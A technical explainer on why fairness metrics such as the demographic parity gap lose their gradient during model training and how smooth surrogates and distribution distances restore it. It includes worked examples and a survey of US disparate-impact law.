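# Training with fairness metrics that have no usable gradient: why they fail and how smooth relaxations work

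## Fairness metrics as comparisons of score distributions

A fairness metric measures how differently a decision system treats two groups of people. Lenders, employers and their regulators apply such metrics to machine-learning models, which learn from past cases to predict, for instance, whether an applicant will repay a loan. Most of the common metrics count how many people in each group the model would approve, divide each count by the size of the group, and compare the resulting rates.

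Many developers want to train the model so that the difference stays small, but standard training adjusts a model in tiny steps, and a tiny step seldom changes the number of approvals. The usual remedy keeps the structure of the metric and replaces the yes/no counting with a smooth function. The metric with true counts, which auditors report, is called the *hard metric*, and the smoothed version is called the *relaxed metric*.

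### Scores, thresholds and group rates

A model of this kind gives each person a *score*, here a number between 0 and 1. A person whose score is above a *threshold* $t$ gets the positive decision (the loan, the interview), and everyone else gets the negative one. The decision is $\mathbb{1}\{f(x) > t\}$, where $f(x)$ is the score of a person with features $x$, and the *indicator function* $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise.

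An example with eight invented applicants can illustrate the main metrics. The four in group A score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and the four in group B score 0.8, 0.45, 0.4 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the model approves three people from A and one from B, so the positive rate is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B.

The *demographic parity gap* is the absolute difference between those rates, here 0.5. When the gap is zero, knowing a person's group doesn't help predict the decision. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) calls this the independence criterion.

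The *adverse impact ratio* divides one group's rate by the other's, so 1 means parity. *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* (Franks and Miroshnikov, 2025) puts the protected group's rate in the numerator. If B is the protected group, the ratio is 0.25/0.75, or one third. When approvals are rare, the gap can be small even though the ratio is far from 1. A lender that approves 1% of the protected group and 2% of the other has a gap of only 0.01 but a ratio of 0.5.

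Neither number depends on who would have repaid. *Equal opportunity* requires that creditworthy applicants from both groups have the same chance of approval, so it compares positive rates only among people whose true outcome was good. This comparison needs trustworthy outcome labels, which the eight applicants lack. In *Fairness Constraints*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) argue that when such labels exist, comparing raw approval rates can mislead, because real differences in outcomes may explain part of the gap. They see a stronger case for comparing raw rates when the labels record past discrimination.

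### Why the law has an interest in group rates

In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court considered an employer that required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with job performance, and both disqualified Black applicants at a higher rate. The Court held that such a practice could violate federal employment law even without intent to discriminate. Lawyers call this *disparate impact*, in contrast to *disparate treatment*, in which the decision itself depends on the person's group. A model that is not given anyone's group avoids disparate treatment but, as Zafar and colleagues point out, may still produce disparate impact, because other features correlate with group and the training data may reflect past unfairness.

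The best-known numerical standard is the *four-fifths rule*, from guidelines on hiring tests that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). Khatti and colleagues write the rule as two inequalities that a training procedure can use, which require each group's positive rate to be at least 0.8 times the other's.

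The approvals for the eight applicants fail the rule by a wide margin, with a ratio of one third. However, agencies may disregard a large difference if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. This difference qualifies, since 34 of the 70 ways to give four approvals to eight people split them between the groups at least as unevenly as three to one. A smaller difference can also count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant.

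A poor ratio does not decide a case on its own. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel describes three steps in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The plaintiff first shows that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer then has to show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. Fair training has a practical use in this last step, since a second model with the same accuracy and a smaller gap looks very much like such an alternative.

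The same opinion, dated 9 June 2026, opposes the doctrine it describes and calls the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional, arguing that they allow liability for effects alone and so push employers towards race-based decisions. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind the guidelines has gone to the White House for review. The National Law Review cites a federal agenda that projected final action in November 2026, taking effect in January 2027.

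Credit law has moved further. On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the "effects test" from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to its *12 CFR Part 1002* page. The bureau now holds that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, a position it had never taken in nearly 50 years, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued in October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from one of the organisations representing them.

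Lenders still have reasons to know their group rates. KPMG (2026) reports the CFPB's statement that the Fair Housing Act and state laws on disparate impact remain unchanged, and American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the strict states. New Jersey's rule is being challenged in court. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports the industry's complaint that the rule forces lenders to make race-conscious choices.

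The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination when its purpose is to change racial balance. If courts accept that view, a developer who trains a hiring model to narrow a racial gap may face legal risk, even if the finished model does not use race as an input.

### When nobody has chosen the threshold yet

The parity gap and the ratio both require a threshold, but there may not be one when the model is trained. A bank may set its threshold months later, depending on how much it wants to lend, or use one model with different thresholds for different products. Franks and Miroshnikov, of the card lender Discover Financial Services, treat an unknown threshold as normal in model development.

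For the eight applicants, parity depends on the threshold. The model approves one person from each group at 0.75 and three from each at 0.35, so in both cases the gap is zero and the ratio is 1. A developer who checked only 0.75 would find perfect parity, but would lose it by later lowering the threshold to 0.5 to lend more freely.

A metric that covers every threshold has to compare the groups' whole score distributions. The convenient description of a distribution is its *cumulative distribution function*, or CDF. For group A the CDF $F_A(t)$ is the probability that a random member of the group scores at or below $t$. Those are exactly the people whom a threshold of $t$ turns down, so the group's positive rate is $1 - F_A(t)$. The ones cancel when we subtract one group's rate from the other's:

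$$\text{parity gap at } t = |F_A(t) - F_B(t)|.$$

In practice analysts have a sample of people and use the *empirical CDF*, the share of the sample with scores at or below $t$:

$$\hat F_A(t) = \frac{1}{m_A}\sum_{i=1}^{m_A} \mathbb{1}\{f(x_i) \le t\},$$

where the sum runs over the $m_A$ sampled members of group A. Its graph is a staircase. With four people in a group, it climbs by 0.25 at each person's score and stays flat in between, so the gap changes only at the eight scores. Each range below includes its lower end and excludes its upper one, apart from the last, which includes both.

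| Threshold | CDF of A | CDF of B | Gap | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 to 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.45 to 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

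The whole-distribution metrics are different ways of boiling the gap column down to one number.

The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance* is the largest gap at any threshold, $\max_t |F_A(t) - F_B(t)|$. Here it is 0.5, which occurs at thresholds from 0.45 up to 0.6. If the distance is 0.1, no later choice of threshold can produce a parity gap above 0.1 on the same data. But the distance depends only on the largest gap, so a model can reduce the smaller gaps at other thresholds without changing it.

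The *Wasserstein-1 distance* is the area between the two CDFs, $\int_0^1 |F_A(t) - F_B(t)|\,dt$. Multiplying each gap in the table by its width and adding the results gives 0.1625. *Retiring ΔDP* (2023) proposes the same quantity as a measure of demographic parity under the name Area Between CDF Curves. The distance is also the average parity gap when the threshold is picked uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and the least average amount by which scores must move to turn one group's distribution into the other's. When the groups are the same size, this least amount can be found by pairing their scores in rank order, highest with highest, and averaging the differences. The four pairs in the example differ by 0.1, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.1, which again average to 0.1625.

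A Wasserstein-1 distance of exactly zero means there is no gap at any threshold, but a small positive distance can still allow a large gap at some thresholds. In the example, the distance is only 0.1625, yet a lender who chooses a threshold of 0.5 gets a gap of 0.5.

The *Cramér distance* squares the gap before integrating, $\int_0^1 (F_A(t) - F_B(t))^2\,dt$, which gives wide gaps more weight. Its value here is about 0.059. The range from 0.45 to 0.6 supplies 46% of the Wasserstein-1 distance and 63% of the Cramér distance. (Some authors take the square root of the integral. Franks and Miroshnikov do not.)

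Both integrals count every threshold equally, which is rarely how a lender sees the matter. Nobody expects to approve applicants at 0.05. Franks and Miroshnikov therefore write a general form, in which $c$ is a cost that compares the two CDF values and $\mu$ is a set of weights on the thresholds, adding up to 1:

$$\int c\big(F_A(t), F_B(t)\big)\,\mu(dt).$$

If $c$ is the absolute difference and the weights are equal over the whole range, this is the Wasserstein-1 distance. Putting all the weight on a single threshold gives the ordinary parity gap. A lender who knows only that the cut-off will fall between 0.4 and 0.6 can spread the weight over that interval, and the average gap for the eight applicants then rises to 0.4375.

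One choice of weights yields the *rank-based* metric, which averages the gap over the model's own score distribution. In a sample, this means using each person's score in turn as the threshold. The eight gaps add up to 1.5, so the metric is 0.1875. If a developer halves every score, the order of the applicants stays the same, and a threshold of 0.25 produces the decisions that 0.5 produced before. The rank-based metric stays at 0.1875, but the Wasserstein-1 distance falls by half, to about 0.081. The rank-based metric therefore describes the disparity better for a lender who approves a fixed share of applicants, for example the top 30%, whatever their scores. If the cut-off is a fixed score with its own meaning, such as a predicted probability of repayment, distances between scores matter and the Wasserstein-1 distance is easier to defend.

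Each of these metrics also has an equal-opportunity version, which is computed the same way but with both CDFs built only from people whose true outcome was good.

### Gradient descent and the fairness penalty

Training a model means choosing its *parameters* $\theta$, the adjustable numbers inside it, so as to make a *loss* $L(\theta)$ small. The loss measures how badly the model's scores fit the known outcomes of past cases. *Gradient descent* works out the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and moves all the parameters a short way downhill: the new $\theta$ is $\theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $\nabla L$ is the gradient and $\eta$ sets the length of the step. The computer repeats this many times. To make fairness part of the goal, a developer adds a *fairness penalty* and minimises

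$$L(\theta) + \omega B(\theta),$$

where $B$ is the unfairness metric and the weight $\omega \ge 0$ sets how much it counts. At $\omega = 0$ training ignores fairness, and a larger weight typically buys a smaller $B$ at some cost in predictive accuracy. Repeating the training with several weights produces a range of models from which the lender can choose later. The developer needs to know people's groups to compute $B$, but the finished model can score new applicants without that information, and both Zafar and colleagues and Franks and Miroshnikov insist on this. Each downhill step now requires the slope of $B$ as well as the slope of $L$, and for a parity gap at a fixed threshold that slope is zero almost everywhere.

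## Why the gradient is zero or missing

### The derivative of a count

A model's parameters affect an approval count only by changing people's scores. The chain rule therefore multiplies two slopes for each person: the slope of the indicator with respect to the score, and the slope of the score with respect to the parameter. For one parameter $\theta_j$ and the empirical CDF of group A,

$$\frac{\partial \hat F_A(t)}{\partial \theta_j} = \frac{1}{m_A}\sum_{i=1}^{m_A} I'\big(f(x_i)\big)\,\frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial \theta_j},$$

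where $I(z) = \mathbb{1}\{z \le t\}$ is the indicator as a function of the score $z$, and $I'$ is its slope.

In a logistic regression or a neural network, scores change gradually with the parameters, so $\partial f/\partial\theta_j$ is an ordinary number. The problem is $I'$. The indicator is 1 for every score up to $t$ and 0 for every score above it, so its slope is zero on both sides of $t$ and undefined at $t$, where it drops from 1 to 0. Every term in the sum is therefore zero, however strongly the parameter moves the scores, unless someone's score is exactly $t$, in which case the derivative does not exist. The parity gap, the adverse impact ratio and the equal-opportunity gap are all computed from such CDF values, so their derivatives are also zero or undefined.

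If training raises the score of the group B applicant at 0.45 to 0.46, or even 0.49, the applicant still falls below the 0.5 threshold and the parity gap stays at 0.5. At 0.51, the applicant is accepted, group B's positive rate doubles, and the gap drops to 0.25 in one jump. The slope at 0.45 is zero, so it doesn't show that a slightly higher score would reduce the gap.

Metrics unrelated to fairness can have the same problem. In *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018) study rate constraints, which limit how often a model makes positive or negative decisions on some set of cases. These include demographic parity, minimum recall, and limits on churn (the share of decisions that change when a new model replaces an old one). They describe the indicators inside these constraints as "not even semi-differentiable", meaning that even a one-sided slope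 can fail to exist at the jump. Accuracy is also a count and has the same defect, so developers train on a smooth loss and report accuracy afterwards.

The indicator also makes the problem non-convex, so a local minimum is no longer guaranteed to be the lowest point overall. In *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026) cite both the lack of a usable gradient and the lack of convexity as reasons for leaving approval counts out of their method. They constrain group averages of the model's outputs instead.

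### What the software returns

Most developers compute derivatives with libraries such as PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX. These libraries use *automatic differentiation*, which records each operation that leads to the loss, then goes back through the record and multiplies the slopes together. The result for a step function depends on the library and on how the code does the counting.

The natural way to count approvals in PyTorch is to compare the scores with the threshold and convert the true/false results to ones and zeros. The result loses the flag that marks it for differentiation, as Frank explains in *Gradient of Threshold function*, a discussion on PyTorch's user forum. PyTorch's built-in step function, `heaviside()`, labels its output "NotImplemented" where the gradient should be. An older release of PyTorch gives rounding up a gradient of zero and marks counting non-zero entries as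 non-differentiable, according to *derivatives.yaml*, Debian's copy of that release's table of derivative formulas. In JAX, differentiating a rounding step gives 0.0 with no error, as the example in *Higher-order derivatives* shows.

TensorFlow often returns `None` instead of a gradient. According to its guide *Introduction to gradients and automatic differentiation*, this happens when a calculation passes through integers or leaves TensorFlow for another library such as NumPy. A developer who feeds scores into an existing NumPy fairness function will therefore get no gradient, even if the metric has a usable one. An `if` statement has a similar effect because TensorFlow records only the branch the program took, not the test that chose it.

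PyTorch is working correctly when it returns a zero gradient for a step function. Its *Autograd mechanics* lists rules for functions that lack a derivative at some points, and the first is to use the true derivative wherever it exists. For a step, that derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump. Frank calls this answer mathematically correct but useless for training, since it doesn't show which direction or how far to move the parameters.

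Whether the developer notices the problem depends on what else is in the loss. In the PyTorch thread *Could not compute gradient for out = (out > 0).float()*, a user differentiated a thresholded output on its own and got an error because the output "does not require grad and does not have a grad_fn". Someone replied that overwriting the positive values with 1 and the negative values with −1 would make the gradients flow correctly. This avoids the error, but the new values are constants, so the gradients that flow are zeros.

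In fair training the thresholded penalty is rarely alone. The loss is $L + \omega B$, and PyTorch can differentiate the sum because $L$ still has a gradient. It treats $B$ as a constant, without a warning, and each step becomes

$$\theta - \eta\,(\nabla L + \omega \cdot 0) = \theta - \eta \nabla L.$$

The penalty appears in the training log but does not affect the weight updates. It may still fall, because training for accuracy also changes the scores, and some of them cross the threshold in a direction that reduces the penalty. Raising $\omega$ from 1 to 1,000 increases the logged total but does not change the trained model.

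A developer can test for this by training twice from the same random seed, with $\omega$ at zero and then at a large value. Identical parameters mean that the penalty is dead. It is quicker to ask the library for the gradient of $B$ alone before training starts. (The weight can still matter if the developer uses the total loss to choose among saved versions of the model, but then it affects the choice and not the training.)

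### Why the population has a slope and the sample does not

In a large population, small changes to a model usually change approval rates in a predictable way.

Let $p_A(t)$ be the density of group A's scores at the threshold, meaning the share of the group per unit of score in a narrow strip around $t$. Let $v_A(t)$ be the average of $\partial f/\partial\theta_j$ among members of A who score at the threshold, which is how fast their scores move as the parameter increases. If the parameter increases by a small amount $\delta$, these scores rise by about $v_A(t)\,\delta$. People who were less than that distance below the threshold now clear it, and they make up about $p_A(t)\,v_A(t)\,\delta$ of the group. The CDF counts the people turned down, so it falls by the same amount:

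$$\frac{\partial F_A(t)}{\partial \theta_j} = -\,p_A(t)\,v_A(t).$$

When group B has the lower positive rate, as in the example, the parity gap is $F_B(t) - F_A(t)$ and its slope is $p_A(t)\,v_A(t) - p_B(t)\,v_B(t)$. The gap narrows if equal shares of both groups are just below the threshold and B's scores there rise faster than A's, or if the scores rise equally fast and a larger share of B is just below. People whose scores are far from the threshold don't affect the slope.

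Suppose that 2% of a large group scores between 0.49 and 0.50. If a parameter change raises every score by 0.01, the positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 rises by 0.02, a slope of 2. In a random sample of four people from that group, the chance that at least one scores in that range is about 8%, and each person who crosses the threshold adds 0.25 to the sample's positive rate. The average rise over all possible samples is $4 \times 0.02 \times 0.25 = 0.02$, the same as for the whole group. But about 92% of samples show no change, and that share approaches 100% as the score increase shrinks. Because a derivative is the limit as the increase shrinks to zero, it is zero in practically every sample. Averaging the samples' slopes therefore gives 0, even though the average positive rate has a slope of 2.

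A larger sample doesn't fix the zero gradient. With a million people, each step of the empirical CDF is only a millionth high and the estimated rate is very accurate, but the slope between steps is still exactly zero. The problem is the estimator, since the same scores contain plenty of information about how many people are near the threshold. A developer can recover a slope from them by replacing the indicator with a surrogate, a gradual function that partly counts people near the threshold.

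The argument assumes that the population's scores have a density at the threshold. If a model uses a few yes/no features and gives thousands of people the same score, they all cross the threshold together, and the population's rate jumps as well.

### Which metrics keep a gradient

A metric is *piecewise constant* in the scores if it changes only in jumps and is flat everywhere else. In *Differentiable Sign or Step Like Function*, another PyTorch forum thread, a user reports getting a zero gradient from every step function they tried, and the reply is that gradient-based training cannot optimise a piecewise constant loss. All the fairness metrics here can be written with empirical CDFs, but only some of them lose their gradient, so being written that way doesn't show whether a metric is piecewise constant.

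The table follows the same applicant from group B upwards from 0.45 while the other seven scores stay put.

| Metric | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity gap at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| AUC between groups | 0.6875 | 0.6875 | 0.6875 | 0.625 |
| Rank-based metric | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.125 |
| Wasserstein-1 distance | 0.1625 | 0.16 | 0.1475 | 0.1225 |
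| Cramér distance | 0.0594 | 0.0575 | 0.0481 | 0.0306 |

The parity gap changes only when the applicant's score crosses 0.5. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, AUC and the rank-based metric do not use that threshold, and change only when the applicant's score rises above the group A member's score of 0.6.

*AUC*, the area under the ROC curve, is a standard measure of how well scores separate two sets of people. It equals the chance that a random member of one set outscores a random member of the other, so it would be 0.5 if neither group tended to rank higher. Group A's member has the higher score in 11 of the 16 possible pairs, which gives 0.6875. Each pair is a yes/no comparison, so AUC changes only when a member of one group overtakes a member of the other. Franks and Miroshnikov observe that ROC-based fairness metrics depend only on rank order. In a sample, this leaves no usable gradient.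 Cotter and colleagues note that a set of rate constraints can approximate AUC, but those constraints also consist of indicators.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance takes the largest gap in positive rates over all thresholds instead of fixing one, but its sample version still has zero slope wherever its slope is defined. A small change in the scores shifts the thresholds where each gap begins and ends, but leaves the height of the largest gap unchanged. The population version can have a nonzero slope. Suppose the gap is widest at a single threshold $t^*$, where group B has the lower positive rate. The two groups' score densities must be equal at $t^*$, since otherwise a slightly different threshold would give a wider gap. The slope of the distance is then $p\,\big(v_A(t^*) - v_B(t^*)\big)$, where $p$ is the shared density and $v_A(t^*)$ and $v_B(t^*)$ are the average rates at which each group's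 scores at $t^*$ change with the model parameter.

A small move in a score does change the Wasserstein-1 distance, because the distance is an area. When the score rises from 0.45 to 0.46, the range of thresholds with a gap of 0.5 gets 0.01 narrower and the range below it, with a gap of 0.25, gets 0.01 wider. The area changes by $0.01 \times (0.25 - 0.5) = -0.0025$, from 0.1625 to 0.16.

Turning the graph on its side makes the gradient easier to see. The *quantile function* of a group takes a share $q$ and returns the score that this share of the group does not exceed. It is the CDF with its axes swapped, so the area between two quantile functions equals the area between the two CDFs, a known result that Franks and Miroshnikov use in defining their metric. For two groups of $m$ people, each quantile function is a staircase whose steps are $1/m$ wide and as high as the group's sorted scores.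 The area is then

$$\hat W_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big|a_{(i)} - b_{(i)}\big|,$$

where $a_{(i)}$ and $b_{(i)}$ are the $i$-th highest scores in groups A and B. This is the rank-order pairing that produced 0.1625 earlier, and it contains no indicators. The scores appear as ordinary numbers, and automatic differentiation can pass slopes back through a sort to the scores that went into it.

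Each score in A is above its partner in B, so the slope is $+1/4$ for everyone in A and $-1/4$ for everyone in B. Gradient descent on this penalty pushes all of A's scores down and all of B's up equally. The slope is undefined when partners tie, and can be undefined when two members of one group swap ranks, but the distance does not jump at these points. At a tie, PyTorch uses the valid slope that is smallest in magnitude, which is zero for an absolute difference. If the groups differ in size, the gradient still exists, but their steps no longer line up, so the plain average becomes a weighted one over the stretches where a step of A overlaps a step of B.

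The Cramér distance also keeps its gradient, but the gradient is uneven across applicants. For B's applicant at 0.45, the slope is the squared gap just below that score minus the squared gap just above it, $0.0625 - 0.25 = -0.1875$. For each of the other three members of B it is $-0.0625$, a third as large. Franks and Miroshnikov give a version of this metric that uses absolute differences between pairs of scores, both between and within groups, and its formula again contains no indicators. For the eight applicants it equals 0.11875, exactly twice the Cramér distance.

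The weights on the thresholds explain the whole division. Take a metric that averages the gap with fixed weights of density $\rho(t)$. If a score $z$ in either group moves up slightly, thresholds that were just above it are now just below it, and the slope is

$$\big(\text{gap just below } z \;-\; \text{gap just above } z\big)\times \rho(z).$$

With equal weights over the whole range, $\rho$ is 1 and the slope is the Wasserstein-1 slope. For the lender whose cut-off will fall between 0.4 and 0.6, $\rho$ is 5 inside that interval and 0 outside. The slope for the applicant at 0.45 becomes $-1.25$, and the slopes for the applicants at 0.2 and 0.9 are zero. As the interval narrows around 0.5, the slope gets steeper for applicants inside it, but fewer applicants are inside. When all the weight is on 0.5, the metric is the ordinary parity gap and no applicant has a usable slope.

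The rank-based metric fails for another reason. It weights the gaps at thresholds equal to the applicants' own scores. When the applicant's score rises from 0.45 to 0.46, the threshold at 0.45 also moves to 0.46, and the gap at that threshold doesn't change.

The gradient of the Wasserstein-1 distance also vanishes if a developer estimates the area by counting approvals at a list of thresholds. With 20 evenly spaced thresholds from 0.025 to 0.975, the average gap is 0.1625, which happens to be the exact area. Moving the applicant from 0.45 to 0.46 crosses no threshold, so the estimate stays at 0.1625 while the true distance falls to 0.16. When the score passes 0.475, the estimate drops abruptly by 0.0125. A finer grid makes the drops smaller and more frequent, but the slope between them is still zero. Drawing new random thresholds at every training step also fails, because a threshold almost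 never coincides with a score.

Franks and Miroshnikov warn that replacing the true CDFs with empirical ones "may not yield differentiable bias metrics". The warning covers a family of metrics and choices of weights, not all of which lose their gradient. For example, the area keeps its gradient when computed exactly but loses it when estimated on a grid. A developer therefore has to check the formula that the code computes, not just the name of the metric.

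### When the scores themselves jump

All of this assumes that $\partial f/\partial\theta_j$, the slope of the score with respect to the parameter, exists and is useful, which isn't true for some popular models. *FAIRRET* (Buyl, Defrance and De Bie, 2023), a framework of fairness penalties for automatic differentiation, describes the usual case of a differentiable neural network with a threshold on its output. The threshold has a zero gradient and a discontinuity. A *tree ensemble* is discontinuous even before a threshold is applied.

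A tree ensemble adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree sorts applicants with yes/no questions, such as whether income is above 40,000, and gives the same number to everyone with the same answers. Raising the cut-off to 40,001 changes no scores unless someone's income lies between the two values, in which case that person's score jumps. Like an approval count, the scores therefore have zero gradient with respect to the cut-offs, except at the jumps, where the gradient doesn't exist.

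Franks and Miroshnikov consider this problem common because lenders work with tabular data, for which they consider tree ensembles better than neural networks. Neither the sorted-score formula nor a smooth replacement for the indicator solves it, because both only supply a slope from the metric back to the scores. The chain rule then multiplies that slope by the model's own slope, which is zero. The exception is the numbers at the ends of the branches. Once the questions are fixed, the score is a sum of these numbers and changes smoothly with them. Some methods adjust a finished tree ensemble through parameters that enter the score in the same additive way.

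A developer who finds a zero or missing gradient can locate the cause by differentiating the average score of one group, which involves no threshold. If that gradient is also zero or missing for every parameter, the problem is in the model or in the code that computes the scores. Otherwise, the problem is in the metric.

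## Choosing a smooth replacement for the step

Relaxed parity metrics share one structure. Let $z$ be a person's *margin*, the distance of the score above the threshold, so that the model approves people with $z > 0$ and rejects everyone else. A surrogate $\phi(z)$ replaces the indicator, and the relaxed parity gap is the difference between the two group averages:

$$\frac{1}{m_A}\sum_{i \in A}\phi(z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{m_B}\sum_{i \in B}\phi(z_i).$$

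In the chain rule, the slope $\phi'(z_i)$ replaces the indicator's zero derivative. The choice of $\phi$ therefore determines which people's scores the penalty can change, as well as how closely the relaxed gap follows the hard one.

A new example with eight people shows how much the choice matters. The four in group A score 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, and the four in group B score 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. At a threshold of 0.5, the model approves 75% of A and 25% of B. In tenths of a point, A's margins are 1, 1, 1 and −3, and B's are 4, −1, −1 and −2. The last column of the table gives each surrogate's average value over A minus its average over B, with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.

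| Surrogate | $\phi(z)$ | Slope | Range | Shape | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | $\mathbb{1}\{z>0\}$ | 0 | 0 or 1 | neither | 0.5 |
| Linear | $z$ | 1 | unbounded | convex and concave | 0 |
| Hinge | $\max(0, 1+z)$ | 1 above −1, else 0 | 0 upwards | convex | 0.25 |
| Convex-concave | $\min(0, z)$ | 1 below 0, else 0 | 0 downwards | concave | 0.25 |
| Log-sigmoid | $-\log\sigma(-z)$ | $\sigma(z)$ | 0 upwards | convex | −0.196 |
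| Sigmoid | $\sigma(z)$ | $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$ | 0 to 1 | neither | 0.150 |
| Tanh of the positive part | $\tanh(3\max(0,z))$ | $3(1-\tanh^2 3z)$ above 0, else 0 | 0 to 1 | neither | 0.496 |
| Ramp | $z+\tfrac12$, cut off at 0 and 1 | 1 within ½ of 0, else 0 | 0 to 1 | neither | 0.5 |
| Smoothed step | $\tfrac12+\tfrac32 z-2z^3$ within ½ of 0, then flat | $\tfrac32-6z^2$ within ½ of 0, else 0 | 0 to 1 | neither | 0.5 |

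The linear surrogate gives a gap of zero for a model that approves three times as many people from A as from B. The log-sigmoid gives a gap with the wrong sign, so penalizing the absolute value of that gap would push A's scores up and B's down, which can only widen the real gap. The ramp gives the exact gap, but all eight people are on its flat parts, so the gradient is zero for each of them.

Developers accept a poor fit to the step in order to keep the problem convex, so that gradient descent cannot get stuck in a bad local minimum. But a parity gap subtracts one group's average from the other's, and the negative of a convex function is concave. Only a linear function is both convex and concave, so of these surrogates only the linear one keeps a two-sided limit on the gap convex. Even then, the score has to be linear in the parameters, as it is in logistic regression. Training a neural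 network is a non-convex problem whatever the penalty, so a convex surrogate helps much less there.

### The linear surrogate and the covariance constraint

Zafar and colleagues limit the covariance between a person's group and the signed distance to the decision boundary. This is the linear surrogate multiplied by a constant. Code group A as $g_i = 1$ and group B as $g_i = 0$, so that the average of $g$ is $m_A/N$, where $N$ is the total number of people. Then

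$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(g_i-\bar g)\,z_i = \frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{m_B}{N}\sum_{i\in A} z_i - \frac{m_A}{N}\sum_{i\in B} z_i\right] = \frac{m_A m_B}{N^2}\,\big(\bar z_A-\bar z_B\big),$$

where $\bar z_A$ and $\bar z_B$ are the groups' average margins. Zero covariance means equal averages and nothing more.

When a developer picks a covariance limit, the constant determines how far apart the groups' averages can be. With groups of equal size, the constant is 0.25, so a limit of 0.01 allows the averages to differ by 0.04. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses a bank's marketing data in which one age group has 39,210 clients and the other has 1,978. The constant for those groups is about 0.046, so the same limit allows a difference of 0.22.

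Two groups can have equal average scores but very unequal decisions. Among the eight people, one score of 0.9 in group B offsets three rejections. *Fairness-aware Classification* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2019) gives an example in which the relaxed difference is 0 and the real one is 0.25. In its second example, the real difference is 0 and the relaxed one is 0.5, so a tight limit on the relaxed metric would rule out a model that is perfectly fair by the hard metric.

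The gap computed with the linear surrogate also does not depend on the threshold. If the lender in the example lowers the threshold to 0.35, the model approves three people from each group and the hard gap disappears. The linear gap is zero before and after, because lowering the threshold adds the same amount to everyone's margin, and that amount cancels in the subtraction. In *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) prove that two models that differ only in their intercepts (the constant each model adds to every score) have the same linear gap, even if their hard gaps differ.

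Flexible models make the mismatch worse. Lohaus's group trained kernel classifiers, which can have very irregular decision boundaries, on 1,000 people from Adult, a census data set used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. When they allowed the model to be complex, tightening the fairness limit had no effect on the hard gap. They attribute this to the model's ability to satisfy the limit by changing a few people's scores by a large amount, which shifts a group's average but changes hardly any decisions. With simpler models, which are less able to do this, a tighter limit did reduce the hard gap.

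Donini and colleagues give a theoretical guarantee for the linear surrogate that holds if the scores stay close enough to the decisions on average. But this condition is itself non-convex, so they check it only after training. Lohaus and colleagues point out that by then a developer can simply compute the hard gap.

Group averages are still used as a surrogate. In *Online augmented plug-in inference for multi-group fair prediction*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) penalise the squared differences between each group's mean score and the overall mean. They want confidence intervals for the coefficients of a model that learns from a stream of data, one person at a time. Their penalty is a convex quadratic function of the coefficients, so adding it to a strongly convex loss gives a single minimum for the intervals to target. They warn that equal mean scores do not imply equal decision rates and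 that a smaller penalty need not mean a smaller hard gap, which they measure separately. In linear regression, such as predicting wages, there is no threshold and the group means are the quantity of interest, so the penalty is not an approximation.

### Convex bounds on the hard gap

Zhang and colleagues reply to their own counterexamples by bounding the real difference from both sides. They first turn the subtraction into a sum. Group B's positive rate is one minus its negative rate, so, ignoring anyone exactly on the threshold,

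$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{m_A}\sum_{i\in A}\mathbb{1}\{z_i>0\}+\frac{1}{m_B}\sum_{i\in B}\mathbb{1}\{z_i<0\}-1.$$

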